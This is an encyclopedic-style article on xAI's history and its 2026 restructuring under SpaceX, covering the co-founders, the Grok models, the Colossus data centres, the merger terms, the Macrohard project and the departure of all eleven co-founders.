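# The April 2026 restructuring of xAI under SpaceX

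## xAI before the merger, 2023 to January 2026

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them, and since 2025 it has also owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. Two months later a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, became xAI's president, told staff that the company was behind its rivals, and put new people in charge of training models, building products and running the computers. The company took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October.

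xAI was just over three years old when Nicolls took over. It had built data centres fast enough to alarm its competitors and had repeatedly reorganised the teams that made its models.

### Founders and staff

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023 with eleven co-founders. In its launch statement, xAI (2023) said its goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk had helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and left in 2018. By early 2023 he was publicly attacking it over its ties to Microsoft. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose besides profit, but had dropped that status by May 2024.

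Most of the co-founders came from the companies xAI meant to compete with. *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) is the source for the details below, except for the entry on Jimmy Ba.

| Co-founder | Before xAI |
| --- | --- |
| Igor Babuschkin | OpenAI for nearly two years; also DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind, more than six years |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind; doctorate from the University of Toronto |
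| Christian Szegedy | Google, nearly 13 years |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google, research scientist |
| Zihang Dai | Google, more than three years |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft's research arm, five years |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI, technical staff |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla, nearly four years as a technical programme manager |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto |

The team was strong and made up mostly of researchers. The launch statement lists some of the field's standard tools among their earlier work, including the Adam optimizer, which sets how far to adjust each number in a model at each step of training. Gizmodo added that team members had worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, and on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Kosic and Nordeen had more practical backgrounds, and Kosic specialized in keeping large computer systems running. Three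 of the eleven had left by the end of 2025. Kosic was the first, returning to OpenAI in April 2024.

xAI began with a small technical staff, and Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, cites an estimate of around 100 employees in June 2024. Musk kept few managers between himself and the engineers. The clearest account concerns X rather than xAI. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described very flat teams and weekly reviews in which engineers showed Musk one or two slides on finished work. According to Briefly's *What's it like to work for Elon Musk?*, Bier said that nearly every engineer got such a review, though some readers doubted this. The Information, a technology news site, described Musk's list of direct reports at xAI in November 2025 as "often in flux". It named Wu and Zhang, both promoted that year, as two of the company's most important figures,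 and Nordeen as Musk's de facto chief of staff. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* later reported that the number of direct reports at times grew to dozens in early 2026, after more co-founders had left.

Under this arrangement, an idea could go from an engineer to a product in a week, but a lot depended on how much attention Musk could spare from the several other companies he was running. He began to follow xAI more closely in the second half of 2025, which, according to The Information, led to a series of reorganisations, demotions and firings on the teams that built models and products.

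By September 2025, the largest group at xAI was its team of about 1,500 data annotators, whom the company called AI tutors. They labelled and explained material from which Grok could learn. xAI dismissed at least 500 of them, a third of the team, on a Friday night that month, while it continued to hire tutors with specialist knowledge in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) adds that the cuts fell on generalists. Both articles rely on Business Insider's reporting.

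### How a model such as Grok is made

The jobs Nicolls assigned in April 2026 followed the stages of building a model. Most of that work runs on GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications at once. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use. A cluster is a large number of GPUs wired together to share one task.

Before training, engineers gather text, computer code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This work needs few GPUs, but mistakes in it affect every later stage.

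Pre-training comes next and usually takes longest. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, its parameters, with random values. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow. The penalty is about 1.6 if that probability was 20% and about 0.1 if it was 90%. The software works out how much each parameter contributed to the penalty and slightly adjusts all of them to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict text.

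A large model doesn't fit on a single GPU, and one GPU couldn't finish the training arithmetic in a lifetime. Engineers therefore split the model across a group of chips, set up many copies of that group, and feed each copy different text. At each step the copies have to combine their corrections before any of them can continue, so one dead chip or slow connection can leave thousands of others idle, and a company with an enormous cluster can still train slowly. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into useful training work. xAI's figure was one of the complaints of April 2026.

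A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is meant to make it do so. In one part of post-training, the model is shown good answers, many of them written or corrected by people such as xAI's tutors. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The GPUs are used both to produce the attempts and to update the model, and producing the attempts can take up most of the time. Post-training used to take little computing power compared with pre-training. xAI (2026) said that reinforcement learning for the Grok 4 models used computing power on the same scale as pre-training.

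Finally, the company runs the finished model for its users, which engineers call inference. The parameters no longer change, and a small group of GPUs can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the cluster. It is hard to serve millions of requests quickly and cheaply. Chips used for inference are also unavailable for training the next model.

### From Grok-1 to Grok 4

xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, four months after the company's public launch, and offered it to paying subscribers on X. It published the model's parameters for anyone to download the following March. Grok-2, in August 2024, was the first version that could generate images. Grok-3 came in February 2025 with a mode for working through a problem before answering, and Grok 4 in July 2025, along with a more powerful version, Grok 4 Heavy, at $300 a month.

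xAI released four major versions of Grok in 20 months, which is quick. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), written for prospective shareholders, SpaceX said that Grok had reached the level of the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, sooner after its first release than any other leading developer had reported for its own models. That comparison favors a late starter, which can use methods that others spent years discovering. By January 2026, Grok 4.1 was the current model and Grok 5 was in training. Grok's image tools had also drawn lawsuits and regulators' attention because users were making sexual deepfakes with them.

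### Colossus

xAI owed its reputation for speed to a building in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 the company turned a former home-appliance factory there into Colossus, a data centre for training Grok-3 and its successors. On 2 September 2024 Musk announced, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs had come online after 122 days of work. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network and so had its own reasons to celebrate, added that only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack of computers and the start of training.

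xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says others had told the company to expect the build to take 24 months. SpaceX's filing gives a similar benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on empty land. The comparison is a little generous to xAI, which started with an existing factory shell. It also trucked in gas turbines to generate electricity on site, and environmental groups objected that it was running them without the necessary permits. Even so, nobody else had assembled a training cluster of this size in close to four months. Leaders at OpenAI and other rivals were anxious and puzzled, The Information reported, and employees of one competing data centre company flew over the site in a propeller plane to photograph the turbines and look for clues about the cooling.

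xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, and reached that size in February 2025. Seven months later Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put Colossus at roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips plus about 30,000 of the newer GB200 type, drawing some 300 megawatts. They judged it still the largest single cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google, which trains across several sites at once.

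By then xAI was well into a second, larger project, Colossus II. It bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis in March 2025, and by 22 August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 cooling units there, enough for about 200 megawatts of equipment. They estimated that xAI had done in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Resistance to more turbines in Memphis had grown, so xAI put the power supply just across the state line, at a disused power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there allowed it to run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. xAI said it ended 2025 with computing power equal to more than a million H100s across Colossus and Colossus II. That figure counts each newer, faster chip as more than one H100, so the number of physical GPUs was lower.

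### The purchase of X, and the money

On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X in an all-share deal. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion minus $12 billion of debt). Musk controlled both companies, so no outside bidder tested either price.

X offered Grok about 350 million posts a day to draw on for current events, and xAI could show the chatbot to everyone who opened the app. But the X and xAI teams still operated largely separately in late 2025, according to The Information.

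The purchase also did not settle how xAI would pay for its data centres. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Colossus II would cost tens of billions of dollars. They wrote that most of the revenue attributed to xAI consisted of transfers from X, which they likened to Musk moving money from one pocket to the other. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that xAI's revenue, excluding X's advertising, was running at about $500 million a year at the end of 2025.

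Investors covered the difference. In May 2024, xAI raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion, using a slide deck that promoted its access to data from Musk's other companies. It raised another $6 billion that December, bringing the total to more than $12 billion. On 6 January 2026, it announced a further $20 billion, exceeding its $15 billion target. The investors included Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Emirati fund MGX and Nvidia, xAI's main supplier. Sacra gives the valuation in that round as $230 billion, nearly ten times the May 2024 figure, though the later valuation included X.

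### Against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January 2026

How far behind xAI was at this point depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering ranked second on 16 January 2026. MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) reproduces the list, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, Anthropic's top model (Claude Opus 4.5) fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ninth.

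Votes of this kind reward answers that people like to read, and they are a weaker measure of factual reliability or performance on long programming jobs. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test deducts points for false answers and is scored from −100 to 100. Around the turn of the year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10 and Grok 4 scored 1, while most models scored below zero. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the contenders for the top of the coding and reasoning benchmarks that winter, and xAI would soon seek outside help with coding.

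According to SpaceX's filing, X and Grok together had about 520 million monthly users at the end of December 2025. About 89 million of them, roughly one in six, used Grok's AI features. xAI's funding announcement in early January 2026 had put the two apps' combined total at about 600 million. SpaceX counted only people with registered accounts and tried to count those who used both apps only once.

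## February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI and Musk divides it into four teams

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. Musk, the chief executive of both companies, announced the deal on SpaceX's website. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. It was the largest merger or acquisition in history, according to the data firm LSEG, cited in Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). Nine days after the purchase, xAI announced that it was dividing into four teams, each with its own product. By mid-March, one of those products was reportedly on hold.

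### The terms

Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. The deal valued SpaceX at just under $527 a share and xAI at about $75.50. Some xAI executives could take $75.46 a share in cash instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. xAI's shareholders got about a fifth of the combined company.

Musk controlled both sides, so once again no outside bidder tested the price. The ratio between the two valuations mattered more than their size, since xAI's shareholders would still have owned a fifth of the combined company if Musk had halved both. xAI's $250 billion valuation was about 9% higher than in its January funding round. SpaceX's share price was 25% higher than the $421 that The Decoder says it was aiming for in a December share sale. Judged by those earlier prices, the ratio was slightly unfavorable to xAI's shareholders.

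SpaceX used a triangular merger, a common structure in which the buyer sets up an intermediate company to merge with the target and keeps the result as a subsidiary. SpaceX used two intermediate companies, both in Nevada. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that under this structure xAI's shareholders would owe no tax on the exchange until they sold their SpaceX shares, which mattered most to early investors with large gains on paper.

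The structure also protected xAI from having to repay its debts at once. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from X and had since taken on at least $5 billion more, including $3 billion of bonds yielding 12.5%. Bond contracts often let lenders demand repayment when a company changes hands, and the merger was arranged to avoid triggering such terms. But Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters that the contracts would presumably have treated SpaceX as an affiliate of Musk and exempted the merger anyway.

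xAI kept its own legal liabilities, including any that might come from the European investigation into Grok's sexual deepfakes. SpaceX does not automatically have to pay if xAI or X loses a case, but it may be more exposed to some of xAI's largest bills. SpaceX's June filing lists three leases under which an xAI subsidiary rents computing equipment for a total of about $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. The equipment belongs to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

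### Data centres in orbit, or cash

Musk's announcement was mostly about putting data centres in space. Gerut (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* that it did not mention Grok. Musk argued that power stations on Earth could not meet AI's demand for electricity, even in the near term, whereas satellites could draw on almost constant sunlight. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprints the calculation that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton supplying 100 kilowatts of computing power, would add 100 gigawatts a year. Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years.

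On this account, the deal would give xAI power that was hard to find on land, and give SpaceX an AI partner and a reason to fly its rockets far more often. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) describes the exchange in similar terms, but adds that the benefit to xAI would come "someday". xAI had already had difficulty with power, and had moved the turbines for Colossus II across a state line after opposition in Memphis.

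The timetable is much harder to believe. According to the announcement, about 3,000 tons of payload reached orbit in 2025, a record year for launches. A million tons a year would be more than 300 times as much. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would have to make 5,000 flights a year at 200 tons each, or about 14 a day. In June, SpaceX still expected Starship to deliver its first payload to orbit later that year.

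Satellites also wear out. SpaceX had applied to the US communications regulator to operate up to a million of them, and if each lasted five years, it would have to replace 200,000 a year. Dataconomy (2026) attributes that figure to analysts at MoffettNathanson but describes it as the number of launches, although the arithmetic gives the number of satellites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Microsoft and many other companies building data centres did not share Musk's forecast. By June, SpaceX was telling investors that it might begin deploying computing satellites as early as 2028 and that the plan might never be commercially viable.

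On 23 March, SpaceX granted Musk, its chief executive, about 302 million shares that vest only if the company's market value passes a series of targets and it completes data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. That is a thousand times the rate in the February announcement. The grant replaced an xAI award that had depended on valuation and on Musk staying in the job. Musk can vote the new shares before they vest, so they have some value to him even if the satellites are never launched.

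Sceptics thought xAI simply needed SpaceX's money. Tech Brew (2026), which called the deal a blood transfusion, reported that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in, while SpaceX had made a profit of about $8 billion in 2025. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) also points to xAI's debts and low revenue.

xAI was not about to run out of cash. At $1 billion a month, the $20 billion it had raised in January would have lasted 20 months. But its costs were climbing quickly. Payments on the Valor leases alone went from $885 million in all of 2025 to $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. Even SpaceX's profit would not have covered a $12 billion annual shortfall. The larger prize was SpaceX's coming sale of shares to the public, which some banks thought could raise more than $50 billion.

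Bond prices are some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Before the merger, xAI's 12.5% bonds sold for 107% of their face value. The price rose to 111% when news of the talks broke and had reached 113.5% two days after the announcement. Bond investors evidently thought xAI would be a safer borrower inside SpaceX.

Both explanations can be true, since data centres in orbit would also need a lot of money. The need for cash better explains the timing, because xAI had large bills to pay in 2026 and the satellites were at least two years away.

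### Four teams

Musk presented the new structure at a staff-wide meeting and posted a 45-minute recording of it on X. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to Wednesday 11 February. AFP's *xAI sees key staff exits, Musk promises moon factories* (2026), citing The New York Times, says it took place the evening before. Two co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, had resigned that week. Babu and Hu, reporting for Reuters, identified the leaders of the four teams.

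| Team | Product | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Main and Voice | The main Grok model, the chatbot and its speech features | Aman Madaan |
| Coding | Models that write software | Manuel Kroiss, who also ran machine learning infrastructure |
| Imagine | Image and video generation | Guodong Zhang |
| Macrohard | Agents meant to do the work of a software company | Toby Pohlen |

Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen were all co-founders.

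Musk told staff that xAI had grown large enough to need a different organisation, and that some people were better suited to a company's early stages than to later ones. The reorganisation was meant to make xAI faster. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," Musk said. Coding was a priority, and he expected xAI's coding model to be among the best in the world within two to three months. He said that by the end of the year people might not bother with programming languages at all, because AI would write binary code directly.

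xAI had a lot of ground to make up. In January, Grok's website received about 3.4% of the world's visits to AI chatbots, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini. Executives had better news about images, saying that xAI's tools had produced six times as many as Nano Banana, Google's popular image generator. To attract researchers, they pointed to the size of xAI's training cluster.

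Organising by product suits a company trying to catch up in several markets at once, because each team has one thing to improve and its leader is answerable for it. If programmers complain that Grok writes poor code, the coding team can collect examples, adjust the post-training and release a fix without waiting for other departments.

The most expensive work is harder to divide among the four teams, because a chatbot, a coding tool and an office agent can all start from the same pre-trained model, and the teams train and run their models on the same clusters. Better pre-training helps every team, but each has a reason to want the GPUs for its own next release. Somebody has to decide whether a month on Colossus should go to pre-training, reinforcement learning for code or making videos for users.

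Nobody on Babu and Hu's list had that as their only job. Madaan was responsible for both the main model and voice, and Kroiss for both the shared training systems and the coding models, so each had a product of their own to favor. Disagreements between the teams would presumably have gone to Musk, who was also running SpaceX and Tesla. Nicolls reorganised the company again in April and gave model training and computing their own leaders.

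Oreskovic (2026) quotes a post in which Musk wrote that the February reorganisation was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, notes that Musk did not say whether those people had resigned or been dismissed. It is hard to tell from outside, because people were already leaving. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted at least six researchers, besides Wu and Ba, who had left in the previous few weeks. xAI said it was hiring aggressively at the same time.

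### Macrohard

Macrohard, whose name plays on Microsoft's, was the most ambitious of the four projects and the first to run into serious trouble. Musk had announced it in August 2025. At the all-hands meeting, he said it was meant to achieve "full digital emulation of entire companies", according to *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*.

The project relied on AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Many coding agents work mainly with text, reading files and issuing commands. Macrohard's agent was supposed to operate a computer as an office worker does, and xAI trained it on screenshots. In principle, such an agent could use any program a person can, including many never designed for automation. It needs many examples of people doing office work on a screen, and more than 600 outside contractors helped collect data for it.

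That work stopped in February. An internal memo said that xAI had found several defects in the model and needed to change how it collected the data, according to Digital Today. xAI expected to resume within two to four weeks, but collection was still suspended in March.

Two of Macrohard's leaders left in February, and Pohlen, who took over, left after 16 days, according to Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent*. Nearly two dozen engineers quit or moved to other teams, and Musk criticised the pace of development. Molla, in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*, adds that there appeared to be a hiring freeze. By 16 March, Macrohard was reportedly on "pause", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*.

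Musk gave a different account on 11 March, when he announced that Macrohard was a joint project of xAI and Tesla, also called Digital Optimus after Tesla's humanoid robot. Grok would decide what needed doing, and Tesla's agent would operate the computer. The agent processes continuous video of the screen instead of separate screenshots, much as Tesla's driving software processes video of the road. The two accounts could both be true, because Tesla's Autopilot team had taken over some of Macrohard's tasks and computing resources, so the project could stall at xAI while part of it continued at Tesla.

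The arrangement, part of the agreement under which Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI, was also awkward for Musk. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) notes that in 2024 he said Tesla had no need to license anything from xAI. Tesla shareholders were already suing him for founding xAI as a separate company.

SpaceX continued to promote Macrohard to investors, saying in its May filing that the platform would "fundamentally transform how companies are structured and operate". Electrek (2026) found the passage ambitious but lacking in details. In June, SpaceX still described Macrohard as under development.

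By mid-March, Zhang had also left, and two of the four teams had lost the leaders Musk had appointed in February. Musk now wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations up.

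## March 2026: managers from SpaceX and Tesla review the staff and the last co-founders leave

Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang left xAI in the second week of March 2026, so only two of the eleven co-founders remained. On 13 March the Financial Times reported that Musk was unhappy with xAI's coding product and had brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to review the staff's work. The newspaper said the managers had dismissed some of the people whose work they found inadequate. Within two weeks, the last two co-founders had also left.

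### Behind in coding

In *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*, Tangermann quotes Musk telling a conference that week that "Grok is currently behind in coding". Musk said he was late because he had been in a big staff meeting about what xAI had to do to overtake its competitors. He thought xAI would overtake them and expected it to catch up by the middle of 2026, a little later than the two to three months he had allowed in February.

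The leading competitors were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer gives one of these tools a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a payment page. The tool finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests and tries again if they fail. One task can involve dozens of calls to the underlying model, so a busy programmer uses far more computing power than someone chatting with Grok, and pays more for it. Employers are also more willing to pay than people who use a chatbot for fun, because they can compare the cost with a programmer's salary.

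xAI needed customers like these. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the market for coding tools at $7.65 billion in 2025, with a projected rise to $22.2 billion by 2030. A tenth of the 2025 market would have been worth more than xAI's roughly $500 million of annual revenue outside X's advertising. The projection may well have been too low. Investors had valued Cursor, a single coding company, at $29.3 billion in November 2025, which is more than the whole market was supposed to sell in 2030. But xAI had won few paying users or corporate customers for its chatbot and coding system, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*, which summarises the Financial Times report.

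Tangermann writes that employees had become worried about the quality of Grok's training data, and Il Sole 24 Ore adds that the managers from SpaceX and Tesla paid particular attention to it. Neither article describes the data's faults.

The complaint is believable, because good data for coding is hard to get. Public code teaches a model the grammar of programming languages and many common patterns. Most of it is finished code, though, and a coding agent also has to navigate an unfamiliar project, notice that something has broken and work out why. Developers usually teach this with reinforcement learning. They take a real project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, ask the model to fix the bug, and run tests on each attempt. The training rewards code that doesn't work if the tests are too weak to catch it, and penalises good solutions if the task description leaves out something important.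 xAI had plenty of GPUs, but more of them would only have sped up training on the same flawed tasks.

Data problems had already delayed Macrohard, which makes it a little more likely that the coding team's problem was real and not just an excuse from staff.

### The "fixers"

The Financial Times called the visiting managers "fixers". Babu reports in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* that they audited xAI and let several employees go. Tangermann's headline mentions "sweeping layoffs", but the article gives no number. *The xAI exodus*, a summary of a Business Insider article, mentions dozens of departures around this time, but that figure covers a longer period and seems to include people who resigned. The fixers may therefore have dismissed fairly few people, while the company was losing many more.

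The account of the review comes from unnamed sources. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Musk did not mention the dismissals in his posts about rebuilding the company, but nothing he said publicly contradicts the report.

Managers from a rocket company and a carmaker were an unusual choice to assess AI researchers. Tesla trains large neural networks for its driving software, so some of its people could probably recognize good training data. Any competent engineer can also check whether a program runs or a dataset is full of duplicates. An outsider would find it much harder to judge a researcher whose last few experiments failed, because most experiments fail and the reviewer has to decide whether they were worth trying. But the managers had no stake in xAI's earlier decisions, and the people who had made those decisions were poorly placed to review them.

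Zhang was the most senior person Musk reportedly pushed aside. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Musk blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and relieved him of his main duties. Zhang told colleagues he was leaving and confirmed it on X on 12 March. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, also left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

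It is unclear why Zhang would have taken the blame. The February list of team leaders put Manuel Kroiss in charge of coding and Zhang in charge of Imagine, but *The xAI exodus* has Zhang leading both Imagine and Grok Code. Il Sole 24 Ore, whose English text is an AI translation, calls him head of pre-training, while The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) says that Kroiss led pre-training. The sources disagree about whether Kroiss was running pre-training or Grok Code at the end.

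He may have done both, since the February list also showed him in charge of the shared machine learning infrastructure. Or Musk may have reassigned people between February and March, as he often did. If reporters with sources inside xAI could not agree on who was in charge of coding, some of the staff may not have been sure either, which would have made it hard to know whose work to fix.

### Rebuilding and rehiring

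On 12 March, the day before the Financial Times report, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around". He said it was being rebuilt and that Tesla had gone through something similar. SpaceX had bought xAI less than six weeks before the post.

For Musk this was an encouraging precedent, because Tesla survived its early troubles and became the world's most valuable carmaker. But for years Tesla faced few established manufacturers that were trying hard to sell electric cars. Anthropic and OpenAI already had popular coding tools and were improving them every few months, so xAI would have to rebuild and gain on them at the same time.

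The Next Web argues that Musk's admission also strengthened the case of Tesla shareholders who were suing him over the carmaker's investment in xAI. According to the article, Musk also said that xAI's coding tools simply did not work. That goes further than his reported remark at the conference, where he said only that Grok was behind.

xAI needed to hire people to rebuild. On 13 March Musk apologised on X to the "many talented people" whom xAI had refused a job or even an interview, and said that he and a colleague were going back through old applications. Babu reports that recruiters were contacting rejected candidates, often offering better financial terms than before. xAI had also just hired two engineers from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg.

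It made sense to reconsider past applicants, because they had once wanted to work at xAI and a company that had kept few managers could easily have turned down good people in a hurry. By March 2026, though, the best of them would have had other choices. The Next Web cites reports that Meta was offering its top researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years to stay. xAI was also asking candidates to join during an audit, and employees had complained to the Financial Times that the upheaval was hurting morale and keeping the company from reaching its potential.

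### The eleven departures

The last two exits came in the final week of March. According to *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026), Business Insider reported on Wednesday 25 March that Kroiss had told people he was leaving, and then reported that Ross Nordeen had left on Friday 27 March. Briefly's *And then there were none* describes Nordeen as Musk's right-hand man, who helped coordinate xAI's priorities.

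The table lists all eleven co-founders other than Musk. Some articles give the number as twelve because they include him. Most of the roles and several of the dates come from Nolan and The Next Web. Szegedy's destination comes from a PCMag article reprinted in APH Networks' *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders*, and the information about Yang's illness comes from Futurism.

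| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left | Stated reason, or next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | April 2024 | Returned to OpenAI; did not answer Fortune's request for comment |
| Christian Szegedy | Mathematician and researcher | February 2025 | Research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Left to start a venture capital firm; later founded River AI |
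| Greg Yang | Researcher | January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | 9 or 10 February 2026 | "Time for my next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Wanted to reconsider "the big picture" |
| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard | 26 February 2026 | Wanted to rest and then think about what to do next |
| Zihang Dai | Senior technical staff | Week of 9 March 2026 | Co-founded Epochal |
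| Guodong Zhang | Imagine; also coding, in some accounts | 12 March 2026 (date announced) | Co-founded Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pre-training or coding; accounts differ | Late March 2026 | Co-founded Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's right-hand man | 27 March 2026 | – |

Babuschkin has a venture firm, which The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) describes as an AI safety fund, and a newer company, River AI, which aims to let businesses train and keep their own models. River AI raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, four months after its incorporation. Stanciuc's *River AI raised $1.1bn* (2026) reports that General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round.

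Zhang, Dai and Kroiss, who had all left xAI within about three weeks of one another, launched Epochal on 24 November. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is building AI that forecasts events. Its first product lets AI agents browse the web as it stood on a past date, so they can practise forecasting without seeing what happened next.

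Epochal tested this by having agents forecast 347 open questions from the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket, then repeat the forecasts weeks later using the archived web. The two sets had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The archive therefore seems to reproduce the original conditions well, but the correlation doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts were.

None of the four went straight to a rival laboratory, and Kosic is the only founder in the table who did. Babu reports that researchers were leaving xAI for better offers from competitors, which may have been true of the wider staff but doesn't seem to describe the founders well.

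### Why they left

Some of this was ordinary turnover. Nolan notes that AI researchers often move to other laboratories or start companies, but he found the scale of the losses at xAI unusual even in February, when five of the eleven co-founders were still there. The rate was also unusual for xAI. Three co-founders left in the 33 months to the end of 2025, or about one every 11 months, and eight left in the first three months of 2026. Apart from Yang, who had a medical reason, those eight all left within eight weeks of the merger.

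The founders who publicly explained their departures were polite. Wu thanked Musk for his support and wrote that a small team with AI tools could now "move mountains". Ba also thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team. He predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within a year, and said it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke about the quantity that training software uses to determine which way to adjust a model. Pohlen planned to start by sleeping for more than eight hours.

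Farewell posts are weak evidence about why anyone leaves a job. The founders had good reasons to keep any complaints private, since they probably held shares in a company that was about to go public and might one day want to raise money from people who knew Musk.

Unnamed sources give harsher accounts of the departures. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* cites a Financial Times report that Ba resigned after tension in the technical team over demands to improve the model's performance. Nolan mentions disputes about the pace of product development and says Musk was frustrated that people used xAI's "companions", which are chatbot characters, less than he expected. According to Babu's summary of the March report, researchers were leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out.

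The strongest support for this account is that Theo Wayt of The Information used it to predict the departures. In early February, he reported that Musk was dissatisfied with progress on Grok. When Wu and Ba resigned the following week, Wayt wrote that more senior people would probably leave soon. Five more co-founders had left by the end of March.

Musk said in February that some people are better suited to a company's early stages. This is often true of start-ups, and it could apply to researchers who preferred experiments to deadlines. It is less convincing for Zhang, Kroiss and Pohlen, whom Musk had just put in charge of three of his four new teams. If he thought then that they were right for the next stage, either he or they changed their minds very quickly.

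Dismissals are also hard to separate from resignations. Wayt writes that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit. According to the Financial Times, Musk took away Zhang's main duties and Zhang then resigned, which falls somewhere between the two. There is no comparable account of how Dai, Kroiss and Nordeen came to leave.

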